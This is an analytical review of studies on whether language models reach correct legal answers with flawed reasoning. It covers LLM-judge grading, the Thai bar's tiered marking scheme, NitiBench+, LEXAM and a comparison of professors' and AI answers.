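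The headline figure of 40% for GPT-4o can't be corrected this way because nobody checked the judge's grading of its answers. The judge was also GPT-4o, so it may have missed its own mistakes, which would make 40% too low. But the longer answers also gave it more chances to flag errors that weren't there, which could make the figure too high.

The result also depends heavily on the judging model. When Mishra and colleagues ran the same prompts on Gemini-1.5-Flash, it recognized only about 21% of the error-free steps in Mistral-7B's answers. Almost no five-step answer would pass that judge, so the flawed share would be close to 100% for any model. Other judges err in the opposite direction. In the Korean study by Lee and colleagues, the judge often credited an answer with covering or correctly deciding an issue when lawyers disagreed, but rarely denied credit that lawyers gave. That judge had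 to check for specific issues from a court's judgment, whereas the civil procedure judge had to look for errors. A model asked to look for errors may well find some that aren't there.

The civil procedure judge is too lenient on answers that reach the right conclusion from incomplete premises, because it can't tell whether a set of true steps is sufficient. LegalBench's analysis mark penalizes such answers. The students found only one among 120 answers, so the leniency probably makes little difference to the figures.

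### Marla's move to Denver

A disputed flag can look reasonable until one reads the flagged step. Mishra and colleagues illustrate the judge's work with a question about domicile, which determines a person's state citizenship for diversity jurisdiction. A person's domicile is the most recent state where they have lived with the intent to remain indefinitely, meaning without a plan to leave at a definite time or when a definite event occurs.

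Marla, who grew up in Montana, moves to Denver for a two-year hairdressing course. If she likes the course, she'll finish it and look for work in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly in Montana. If she doesn't, she'll quit and look for work, ideally in Denver. Her stay is open-ended, so she is now domiciled in Colorado.

One model reached this verdict for the right reason, that Marla lives in Colorado and has no definite plans to leave. In an earlier step, it had summarized her plans and called her intent "somewhat ambiguous". The judge marked that step as a misinterpretation, reasoning that her plans were open-ended rather than ambiguous, and therefore labeled the answer a right conclusion from false premises.

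The objection has some merit, because a student who thinks that ambiguity counts against an intent to remain will get such questions wrong. But this model didn't draw that inference, and it applied the test correctly in its final step. The paper's own caption for the example also refers to Marla's "ambiguous plans". A law teacher might question the word but probably wouldn't call the reasoning false.

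Mistral-7B also chose Colorado, but its reasoning contains a real mistake. It said that Marla's intent to stay "for the duration of her program" could establish her domicile there. A two-year course has a definite end, so an intent to stay only that long wouldn't be enough. In an example from the question's introduction, Acari, from Hawaii, takes a one-year acting job in California and plans to go to New York afterwards. Acari remains domiciled in Hawaii, but Mistral-7B's reasoning would make California the domicile.

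Both answers count as right verdicts with false premises, but only Mistral-7B's reasoning would mislead someone who applied it to the next case.

### Surface patterns, guesses and harmless errors

Mishra and colleagues infer from the gap between accuracy and correctness that models often reach right answers through superficial patterns, probably learned in training, instead of reasoning. This could be true, since the book was on sale before any of these models existed and its questions have been public as a dataset since 2022. Bongard and colleagues also found a small surface clue in the part of the dataset they reserved for testing. There, a program that only compared the similarity of sentences picked the right option somewhat more often than the 24.5% expected by chance. They found little or no sign of this clue in the rest of the dataset.

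But the study includes no experiment that could separate learned patterns from other causes. The obvious one would be to change a decisive fact, for example by giving Marla a job in Montana that starts the day her course ends. The right answer would then be Montana, but a model that had memorized the question or associated its wording with Colorado would still answer Colorado.

Guessing could explain much of the gap. With four options, random guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones, so we can estimate how many right answers were lucky from the number of wrong ones. GPT-3.5-turbo got 102 questions wrong, which suggests that 34 of its 73 right answers, or 47%, were lucky. Its flawed share was 48%. For Mistral-7B, guessing would account for 56% of right answers, and the flawed share was 65%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 41% and 70%.

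Guessing explains less for the stronger models. GPT-4o's 46 wrong verdicts imply about 15 lucky ones, or 12% of its right verdicts, which leaves most of the 40% to other causes, including false alarms. In the human grading, however, guessing could account for all the flawed right answers. GPT-4-turbo got 12 of the 30 questions wrong, which implies 4 lucky verdicts, and the students found 3 flawed ones. For the other three models, too, they found no more than guessing predicts. Well-designed traps attract some of the guesses, so luck probably contributes less than these estimates. Still, the human results can be explained without memorized patterns.

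The answer options can also lead a model to the right answer despite a faulty argument. Three of the four options in the Marla question give Montana, each for a different reason, so a model that concludes Colorado by any reasoning has only one option left. That option also includes the correct reason, which is that she lives there and intends to remain indefinitely. A model might be able to identify a good reason among the options even if it couldn't have produced it.

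Finally, some errors are harmless because no later step depends on them, like the mistake about Pollux being a company. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps support which others in answers to mathematics and science problems. In the three reasoning models studied, 79.6% of faulty steps never fed into a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Those models write hundreds of steps and abandon many lines of thought, so unused errors should be much rarer in a five-step legal answer. Legal errors also seem to spread. In the Korean cases, a model that decided a sub-issue wrongly was much less likely to be right about the issue that depended on it.

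My reading of all this would be that several causes overlap, and that the data can't apportion them.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by describing them to the models in advance. This raised a Llama model's accuracy under all four prompting methods, by up to 4 percentage points. It raised Gemini-1.5-Flash's accuracy under two methods and lowered it under the other two. They scored only the verdicts in this experiment, so we don't know whether the warnings improved the reasoning.

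### Later studies of legal reasoning, step by step

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so 40% isn't an estimate for current models. Later studies have graded newer models' reasoning step by step, but none of those described here gives a comparable figure.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* by Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) is the closest study. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks four questions in such cases: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it to, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students rated, from 1 to 5, how fully the model dealt with each question compared with the court's judgment.

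GPT-5.4 nearly always went through all four steps, even when the prompt didn't mention them. Its verdicts matched the court's in 77% to 82% of the 22 cases, depending on the prompt. But the court had found a violation in 77% of those cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. The average rating was 4.27 for answers with right verdicts and 4.20 for answers with wrong ones. The correlation between reasoning quality and a right verdict was 0.08, which is close to zero.

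Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning. I put less weight on the correlation than they do. It comes from 60 ratings of 22 cases, nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, and the students' exact scores agreed little more than chance would predict. The study could easily have missed a real relationship of moderate strength. The comparison with always answering "violation" is more informative, because it shows that the verdicts alone give no evidence of legal skill in this set of cases.

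The study also suggests that step-by-step grading is difficult to apply to newer models. GPT-5.4 used more text on hidden reasoning than on its visible answer, and OpenAI doesn't release the hidden part, so the students could grade only the finished argument. An error in that argument may have had no effect on the model's decision, and the argument may leave out errors that affected it.

Evidence from German law suggests a closer link between verdicts and reasoning. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 531 short questions. An LLM judge graded the written answers on the result, legal knowledge, application of the law to the facts, and clarity. GPT-5.4 got 79% of the yes-or-no verdicts right and earned a passing grade on 82% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 got 81% of the verdicts right and passed on 86% of its answers. If a large share of right verdicts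 had come with poor reasoning, we'd expect fewer passes than right verdicts. But the totals don't show whether the answers with right verdicts were the ones that passed, and an answer can pass with errors that would fail it on Mishra and colleagues' correctness score.

Misinterpretation is also a common error in other legal systems. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) sorts errors in explanations of Vietnamese law into nine types and finds that misinterpretation and examples with legally wrong conclusions are among the most persistent. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports "wrong conclusion from false premises" as a dominant pattern, but uses the phrase for models that accept a false premise and then argue from it.

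Some researchers now use step-level grades to correct or train legal models. *LegalReasoner* (2025) has a verifier for court judgments that rates each step on three criteria and flags the step if its lowest rating is below a threshold. Using the lowest rating catches more errors, but a sound step can then be wrongly flagged on any of the three criteria, and these false alarms accumulate over the steps, as they do for the civil procedure judge. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewards Chinese legal models for reasoning that is complete, correct, in order and free of repetition. For tasks with a prescribed sequence of steps, a program checks whether each step is of the right type and in the right place, but a step could pass that check and still misstate the law.

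## The Thai bar examination's marking scheme

Mishra and colleagues fail a whole answer for one faulty step. Thai bar examiners instead grade the reasoning on a scale, and the mark depends on both that grade and whether the final answer is right. Under their official scheme, a right answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 mark out of 10, while a wrong answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4.

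Such a scheme looks well suited to finding right answers with poor reasoning, but graders can disagree about which reasoning is poor. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers. The examiners disagreed sharply over three answers that reached the right result without naming the rule that decides the case.

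### Eight tiers

The Thai bar examination qualifies people to practice law in Thailand, and nobody can become a judge there without passing it. Candidates write essays, and an examiner gives each one 0 to 10 marks. Since 2014, a Thai Bar Council regulation has told examiners to consider the final answer and the reasons together. They decide whether the final answer matches the gold answer, judge the quality of the reasoning, and choose a mark from the range for that tier:

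| Quality of reasoning | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0 (tier 1) | 0–1 (tier 4) |
| Somewhat acceptable | 1–2 (tier 2) | 2–5 (tier 5) |
| Acceptable | no tier | 5–6 (tier 6) |
| Good | 2–4 (tier 3) | 7–8 (tier 7) |
| Very good | no tier | 9–10 (tier 8) |

A right answer adds more marks the better the reasoning is. Based on the midpoint of each range, a right answer adds half a mark when the reasoning is unusable and 4.5 marks when the reasoning is good. The ranges also overlap, so the mark alone doesn't always identify the tier. A candidate with 1 mark may have given a right answer with unusable reasoning or a wrong answer with somewhat acceptable reasoning.

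The Bar Council issued the regulation to make examiners use their discretion more uniformly. The translated text doesn't explain the weights, but there are good reasons for them. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company must pay, and under this scheme a lucky guess earns almost nothing. A candidate who reasons well but reaches the wrong conclusion gets some credit, though the cap of 4 keeps a wrong answer below half marks, roughly the passing level. This seems sensible for an exam taken on the way to becoming a judge, because a judge's wrong decision harms the losing party however well the judge argues for it.

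According to *Technique for Writing Answer to Legal Exam* (ศักดิ์แสง, 2017), a major problem for people who take Thai law exams is that their answers match the official result and still get no marks.

### Students and models under blind marking

In early 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran a mock exam with three questions on partnership and company law. Forty-two law students and practitioners preparing for the bar wrote their answers by hand for up to three hours. Eight language models answered the same questions without search tools. The team copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet and shuffled all the booklets. The examiners didn't know that any of the answers came from models.

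The humans averaged 12.04 marks out of 30 and the models 13.12. With only eight models, the margin of error on that difference is more than four marks either way, so the models' higher average doesn't show a real advantage. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 each, one mark below the best human, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. The other five scored between 8 and 12. Three of the eight models and 15 of the 42 humans reached the conventional pass mark of 15. The paper's text says two models reached it, but its table shows three. Newer models have since replaced most of these eight.

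The models did worst on a question about a partnership that sells grilled chicken. One of three partners buys 100,000 baht worth of chicken although the other two object. Section 1033 of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code forbids a partner from making a contract over another partner's objection, but it applies only among the partners. Under Section 1050, all partners are liable to outsiders for anything one of them does in the ordinary course of business, so the seller can claim from all three. A candidate who considers only Section 1033 will probably conclude that only the partner who bought the chicken must pay, so leaving out a step here tends to produce a wrong answer.

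On the company-law question, by contrast, candidates could leave out the decisive step and still get the right answer.

### Twenty refrigerators and a missing exception

On February 26, 2012, the shareholders of Jipatha Electricals, an electrical appliance dealer, replaced its three directors. The company registered the change two days later, but by March 1 the Royal Gazette, the government's official journal, had not yet published it. That day, two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators from Arctic Cooling in Jipatha's name and kept them for themselves. Must Jipatha pay Arctic Cooling for the refrigerators?

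The gold answer is yes, for these reasons:

- Section 1023 generally lets a company rely on a registered change of directors against outsiders, so Jipatha could argue that the former directors had no authority.
- Section 1023/1 makes an exception. A company can't use that argument to escape liability to an outsider who acted in good faith.
- Nothing suggests that Arctic knew of the change, and the Gazette hadn't published it, which would have counted as notice to everyone. Arctic therefore acted in good faith.

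The general rule alone favors Jipatha, but the exception reverses the result. In the second part of the question, two of the new directors order refrigerators from another supplier, and Jipatha refuses delivery because the Gazette hadn't published their appointment. Jipatha is liable here too, because the directors' authority didn't depend on publication.

Three of the five answers that everyone marked gave the right results without naming Section 1023/1. The table shows the marks from the three examiners, A, B and C, and from the three models that the team studied most closely as judges:

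| Contested answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A wrote that answer 1 omitted "the decisive provision" and deserved minimal credit. Examiner B found the provision "implicit but not named". The regulation doesn't specify whether reasoning with such an omission is unusable or still good. Six marks out of 30 could easily decide whether a candidate passes.

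### Is the omission a flaw?

In answer 1, the candidate argued that outsiders couldn't be taken to know about the new directors because the Gazette hadn't published the change. The candidate added that buying refrigerators was part of Jipatha's business, and concluded that the law protects Arctic. This argument comes close to the good-faith exception, but the candidate never considered what Arctic knew.

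Suppose Arctic's sales manager had heard that the shareholders had removed the two directors. Arctic would no longer be acting in good faith, so the exception wouldn't protect it. Under the candidate's argument, Arctic would apparently still be protected, because the Gazette hadn't published the change. The answer therefore omits the good-faith condition as well as a section number, and someone who reused the argument could get another case wrong. Lee and colleagues would probably call this a decomposition error, since the candidate never raised good faith.

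There is also a case for leniency. Examiner B, the main examiner for this question, had named Section 1023/1 as the ground for the result in the gold answer but still gave 7 marks to a response that omitted it, so the omission can hardly make the reasoning worthless.

A mark of 1 also seems too low for the answer as a whole. Under the regulation, examiners must score each issue separately when a question raises several, and the gold answer allots 5 marks to each part of this one. On the second part, the candidate correctly explained that the new directors had authority from the shareholders' vote, whether or not the Gazette had published it. Examiner A noted no fault in that part in the comment. An examiner who found the first part unusable and the second part good would give 3.5 to 4.5 marks in total. When the parts are scored separately, the dispute over the exception accounts for about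 3.5 marks, about half the gap between A and the others.

The paper describes Section 1023 in two different ways, which makes the dispute harder to settle. According to the gold answer, a company can rely on a change of directors once it has registered the change. According to the discussion of answer 1, the change binds outsiders only after publication in the Gazette. If the second description were right, the candidate's argument would be complete without the exception.

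Some of the graders' disagreement seems to be about what the candidates wrote, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues say that all the graders saw the same omission and disagreed only about how to classify it. The translation of answer 1 cites only Section 66, on a company's purposes, yet examiner A and all three judges described the candidate as using Section 1023. They may have meant that the argument relied on Section 1023 implicitly. On answer 2, Claude wrote that the candidate had relied on Section 1023/1, while Gemini wrote that the candidate hadn't named it.

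The Thai scheme marks errors and omissions on one scale, so examiners have to decide how serious an omission is compared with an error. LegalBench's two marks would separate them more clearly, because an answer whose only fault was an omission would lose just the analysis mark.

That decision has a large effect on the flawed share. The examiners' marks imply that 12 of the 15 answers had the right result, because a wrong one can't earn more than 4 and the examiners agreed that the three contested answers were right. (This is approximate, since a mark for a two-part question can combine a right part with a wrong one.) The table shows how many of these 12 each examiner would count as flawed under two standards:

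| Examiner | Flawed if below "good" (under 7 marks) | Flawed if below "acceptable" (under 5 marks) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 12 (67%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| B | 4 of 12 (33%) | 0 of 12 |
| C | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0 of 12 |

Only one of the five participants whose answers everyone marked was a model (Claude 4.6 Opus), so these shares mostly describe human work. But the same problem would affect any study that relied on a single examiner.

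### How 26 language models marked the contested answers

Each LLM judge received the question, the regulation, the gold answer and the candidate's answer, as the examiners did, and returned a tier, a mark and a short justification. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then sorted the judges by their average mark on the three contested answers. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5, which put them in or near the lenient examiners' range of 6 to 8. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.83. No judge matched examiner A's strict reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with an average of 2.33, but its marks were inconsistent (5.5, 1 and 0.5).

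The lenient group included large and small models from many companies. Seven of the eight models that had taken the exam were in it, including the two highest scorers and the lowest, so skill at writing answers didn't make a judge stricter.

Lenient grading took several forms, though. Sixteen of the 22 averaged between 6 and 8, while four were slightly below that range and two above it. All three of the closely studied judges rated the reasoning in answer 1 as acceptable, a tier below the lenient examiners' "good". GPT-5.4 Mini's justifications consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, yet it gave the contested answers 7.5 to 8 marks because the conclusions were right. Marking this way defeats the purpose of the scheme.

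The absence of strict graders among the 26 judges doesn't establish that language models are biased toward leniency. If a third of all competent graders were strict and the judges were independent draws from them, the chance that none of the 26 would be strict would be (2/3)^26, or about 1 in 38,000. But the judges aren't independent, since they learned from much of the same text and received the same prompt. Strict examiners could also be much rarer than one in three. A sample of three is too small to show whether most Thai examiners would agree with A or almost none would.

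Developers could make the imbalance worse by choosing the judge model that agrees best with the average human mark, as they often do. Two of the three humans here were lenient, so a model that consistently graded like A would score badly on that measure and not be chosen, even if A were right.

### What agreement of 0.77 measures

The three examiners reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 on the 15 answers, and the three closely studied judges reached 0.77. The statistic compares two average squared differences:

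$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two graders' marks for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole set. Alpha is 0 if graders' marks for the same answer differ as much as marks picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

| Graders | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examiners | 5.97 | 9.31 | 0.36 |
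| Three LLM judges | 1.17 | 4.98 | 0.77 |

The three contested answers account for 72% of the examiners' disagreement. Without them, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges, so agreement within each group is about the same on the remaining answers. On the company-law question alone, the examiners' alpha is −0.34. Their overall alpha of 0.36 is therefore not evidence that Thai examiners generally mark inconsistently.

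High agreement among judges isn't evidence that they are accurate. If three judges gave 7 marks to every right result and 1 to every wrong one, without reading the reasons, their alpha would be a perfect 1, but they would miss every flaw that the scheme is meant to catch.

A milder version of this happened with one of the grilled-chicken answers. Examiners B and C thought the candidate had reached the wrong result but reasoned well, and gave 4 and 3 marks. All three judges treated the result as right and gave 4, 4 and 5.5. If the examiners were correct, the judges all made the same mistake on the easier half of the scheme, which raised their alpha.

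Some of the judges' agreement also comes from having the same materials. Their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the team withheld the regulation and to 0.47 when it withheld the gold answer. Judges that compare an essay with the same gold answer will tend to give similar marks, even if that answer is incomplete.

These figures come from a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and for the judges' from 0.54 to 0.91. The examiners also didn't compare marks on practice answers beforehand, because the team wanted to measure how examiners differ when they work alone. A short discussion, or one more sentence in the regulation about missing provisions, might have removed most of the disagreement. The study shows that a split like this can happen, but three answers to one question are too few to estimate how often.

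### What NitiBench+ can and can't show

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) used the same scheme in November 2026 to test 33 models, many of them current. Its 1,670 cases came from the decisions of three Thai courts, and the models had to give a verdict, reasons and the relevant sections of law. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro again served as judges, and the score was the middle of their three marks.

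The paper doesn't report how many answers fell in each tier, so it doesn't show directly how many right verdicts came with poor reasoning, but its averages set some limits on that number. Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, received the text of the sections that the court had relied on. In cases where the law hasn't changed since the decision, 61.2% of their answers reached the court's verdict, and those answers averaged 5.06 marks out of 10.

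Good reasoning starts at 7 marks. Even if every other right answer had scored zero, at most 72% (the average of 5.06 divided by 7) could have scored 7 or more, so at least 28% of the right answers fell short of good reasoning. The share that fell short is probably much higher, because few right answers would score zero. If the good ones averaged 7.5 and the rest 3.5, it would be about 61%. We can't tell from the average how many right answers were worse than acceptable, because nearly all of them could have scored just below that line or just above it.

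The best models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 8.04 over all its answers when it was given the court's sections. Wrong answers can't earn more than 4, so its right answers averaged at least 8.04. This means at most about half of its right answers scored 6 or less, and the real share may be far smaller.

In another experiment, *NitiBench+* gave the 13 open-weight models either the law in force when the court decided the case or the law as it stands today. Today's text lacks the provision that the court applied in cases that depended on since-repealed law. In those cases, using today's text lowered the share of right verdicts only from 58.4% to 53.9%, but the average mark for answers with right verdicts fell from 4.83 to 3.88. Models often reached the court's result without the law that justified it, and a test that scored only verdicts would have missed most of the decline.

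All these marks depend on how the judges treat omissions. The same three judges gave the contested refrigerator answers an average of 5.9 marks, against 1.3 from examiner A. If the strict reading is right, the *NitiBench+* scores are too high for answers that skip a decisive provision, and more right verdicts have poor reasoning than one would infer from the averages. The judges assigned a tier to every answer, so the team could count the tiers without new grading. Thai examiners would still need to check a sample of the right verdicts, especially those that leave out a section the court relied on.

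## Law school exams that ask for an argument as well as an answer

*NitiBench+* scores a verdict and its reasons in the same answer. Law schools often test the two separately, with multiple-choice questions and open questions that need a written argument. *LEXAM* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 exams at the University of Zurich, has both. The paper stresses how much models struggle with the open questions, but the best models scored higher on those than on multiple choice. The two scores measure different things, and neither shows how often a right answer comes from faulty reasoning.

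### The same models on two kinds of question

The exams date from 2016 to 2023 and cover Swiss, European and international law, in German and English. By the fullest count, they contain 7,537 questions, of which 2,841 are open and 4,696 are multiple-choice. (The abstract gives a total of 4,886.) Each open question comes with a reference answer written by a professor and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot and which rule to apply.

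Each multiple-choice question lists two to five legal statements and asks which are correct. The options are combinations of these statements, such as "i and iii". In the main test, each question has one right combination and three wrong ones picked at random.

For the open questions, three LLM judges compare a model's answer with the gold answer, and the lowest of their scores counts. The benchmark's makers checked this method against legal experts. The table shows some of the results:

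| Model | Open questions (score out of 100) | Multiple choice, four options (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 55.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 27.3 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 24.0 |

Newer models have replaced all of these. The multiple-choice questions are hard for people too. On a set of 30 about Swiss law, a bachelor's student got 60% right and a lawyer with doctoral-level training got 80%.

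Weak models do better on multiple choice because random guessing scores 25% there and almost nothing on an open question, so Llama's 24% is no better than guessing.

A flawed share has to be calculated from right verdicts and the rationales given for those same verdicts. The two columns come from different questions, so the gap between them isn't a flawed share. Private law, for instance, makes up 44% of the open questions in the test set but only about 12% of the multiple-choice ones. Treating the gap as a flawed share would also give GPT-5 an impossible value of 1 − 70.2/62.7, or minus 12%.

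The units differ as well. An average of 70 could mean that every answer covered 70% of what the professor wanted, or that 70% of the answers were perfect and the rest worthless. The average also depends on the grading method. Each of the three judges alone gave GPT-5 between 76 and 78, and the score is 70 only because the lowest mark counts.

Researchers could still measure the share of right answers that come with flawed reasoning. The multiple-choice prompt instructed each model to set out the facts, the issue, the rule and its application, and to say why the other options were wrong, before it chose. *LEXAM* scores only the choice, but lawyers could grade the explanations behind the right choices, as the students in the civil procedure study did.

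### More options, fewer right answers

To find out how much the four-option format helps, the benchmark's makers took 385 questions with five statements each. They kept the statements the same and offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. All seven models they tested did much worse as the list grew. The table shows four of them, and its last row is a calculation for an imaginary model:

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
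|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| Imaginary model that knows three of the five statements | 86% | 70% | 47% | 25% |

*LEXAM* links the decline to guessing and to reliance on misleading cues. Guessing among the options can't explain the whole decline. If Gemini either knew the full answer or picked at random, its score of 68.6% with four options would imply about 59% with 32, but it scored 36%.

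Partial knowledge explains the pattern better. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations. The longest list contains all of them, so only a model that judges all five statements correctly can be sure of the right answer. Shorter lists can be solved with less knowledge. Suppose a model is sure of three statements and has no idea about the other two. Four combinations fit what it knows, and one of these is right. If the list has only three wrong options, there is a 73% chance that none of them fits what the model knows, and it can then find the answer by elimination. Otherwise, it guesses among the options that fit. With the same knowledge, this model would score 86% on the four-option list and 25% on the full list.

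A model's 32-option score is a rough estimate of how often it judges every statement in a question correctly. Gemini scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with 32, which suggests that about 48% of its right four-option answers (68.6 minus 35.6, divided by 68.6) came without a correct judgment on every statement. Across the seven models, this estimate ranges from 46% to 73%. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because a long list of similar options may be harder even for a model that knows the law.

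This isn't a flawed share either, because a model that writes "statement ii is false, so only option C is left" has made no mistake, although it hasn't shown that the rest of option C is correct. Another model might judge all five statements correctly for bad reasons. The experiment does show that a right choice among four options is weak evidence that a model knows the law on every point in the question.

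The low scores on the long lists can also be misleading. If a model judges each statement correctly 81% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right on only 35% of questions. More recent models do better, but GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet still each scored only about 52% on questions with 16 options.

### An arbitration clause between three parties

The benchmark's makers also found common failures in the open answers: flawed legal reasoning, citations of wrong or nonexistent laws and decisions, misread questions, inaccurate paraphrases of statutes, and confident conclusions with little analysis. Smaller models also wrote poor German. They give no counts, so we can't tell which failures most often accompanied a right conclusion.

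One exam question shows several of them together. A and B live in Switzerland, and C lives in France. Under their contract, any dispute will go either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A. Does Switzerland's Private International Law Act (PILA) apply in deciding whether the arbitration clause is valid?

The act's chapter on arbitration applies only if the arbitration has its seat in Switzerland and at least one party lives abroad. The gold answer notes a dispute over which parties count. Switzerland's highest court looked at the parties to the proceedings, not everyone who signed the contract. A and B both live in Switzerland, so the act doesn't apply.

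One model answered that it does. The model relied on the wrong article and explained which country's law governs the clause, which is a different question. It never considered where the parties live. The LLM judge gave the answer 0.2 out of 1.

This answer wouldn't count toward a flawed share because its verdict and reasoning were both wrong. If B were starting arbitration against C, one party to the proceedings would live abroad, and the same answer would probably have the right verdict, although the gold answer also questions whether "Switzerland" is specific enough to count as a seat. The answer would then count toward a flawed share, because the model's reasoning would be no better.

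Switzerland has since revised the act, with effect from January 2021. The test now depends on the parties to the arbitration agreement, so C's home in France is enough. *LEXAM* acknowledges that legal changes may have made some gold answers outdated. A grader who applied today's law would probably accept the model's verdict but should still reject its reasoning.

### Sixteen professors compare answers

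Models look much stronger when professors compare the models' answers with those of other professors. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen contracts professors from fourteen US law schools who all teach from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the Stanford-led team chose 40 of them, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical facts, and policy.

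Each professor then answered ten questions that someone else had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook. Finally, the professors made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. They had to choose one answer from each pair and could mark either or both as harmful to student learning.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors |
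|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, models against professors | 75.9% | 74.8% | 24.7% |
| Comparisons won on hypotheticals, models against professors | 74.2% | 72.7% | about 27% |
| Average harmfulness rate | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% |

All sixteen professors chose the models' answers more often than their colleagues'. The best professor won 51% of comparisons with the models and the worst won 3%, and the professors' harmfulness rates ranged from 1% to 40%. When the team later used a language model to rank newer systems, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every system beat the professors' average.

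The professors judged overall quality and didn't grade the reasoning separately. Their instructions were to choose the answer they would rather give a student, considering clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to "ultimately go with your holistic judgment."

One of the hypotheticals shows how such a judgment can reward wrong reasoning. Someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" when the swimmers are halfway there. The winner can claim the prize because an offer of this kind becomes irrevocable once someone has begun to perform. Suppose one answer says the winner can claim it because a revocation must be in writing, and another says the winner can't because nobody signed a contract. The professor has to choose one and would probably choose the first, which would then count as a win despite its wrong reason.

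The harmfulness rate comes closer to a count of errors, and it suggests that few of the models' answers contained mistakes a professor would consider serious. But marking an answer as harmful was optional, and professors might well let a small misstatement pass. Some questions, such as why courts disfavor punitive damages in contract law, also have no right verdict. The 3.5% average for the two models therefore isn't an estimate of their flawed share.

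Better writing could also have won comparisons without better law. Salinas and colleagues tried to account for this by measuring seven features of each answer:

- length
- organization
- signs of nuance
- references to legal authority
- confidence of tone
- readability
- teaching devices, such as questions to the student

Longer answers won more often. The team estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival would win about 65% of the time. Answers that were more readable or used more teaching devices won less often, and the other four features made no clear difference.

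The models won more comparisons than these features predicted, and the team infers that content explains part of their advantage. This seems likely, but the controls can't prove it. They measure only wording and sentence structure, so the remaining advantage could include fluency or tact that none of the seven features captures.

The professors were also at a disadvantage because the team asked them to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer, to avoid research, and to write as they would speak after class. The team told the models to keep to a similar length, but a three-minute limit is no disadvantage to them. The comparison is fair for questions after class, when professors are in a hurry, but it is weaker evidence of who would write the better exam answer or legal opinion.

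Agreement among the judges is also weaker evidence of a shared professional standard than Salinas and colleagues suggest. They argue that the professors shared one because they agreed more often than the minimum possible given the models' win rates. But judges who choose independently will usually agree more often than that minimum. On hypotheticals, Gemini won 74% of its comparisons with professors. Two judges who each independently chose Gemini 74% of the time would agree in 62% of cases (0.74² + 0.26²), and the professors agreed in only slightly more, about 65%. On policy questions they agreed in about 77% of cases, while independent choices would produce no more than about 65%. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore weakest on the questions that require applying a rule to facts.

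### From C+ to A+ on American exams

Professors have also graded models on ordinary exams. In the first well-known trial, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, tested ChatGPT on four exams at the University of Minnesota, with 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions. They mixed its answers in with those of real students and graded them blind. ChatGPT averaged a C+, which was enough to pass all four courses. The students averaged a B+, according to ABA Journal's *Can a chatbot earn a JD?*

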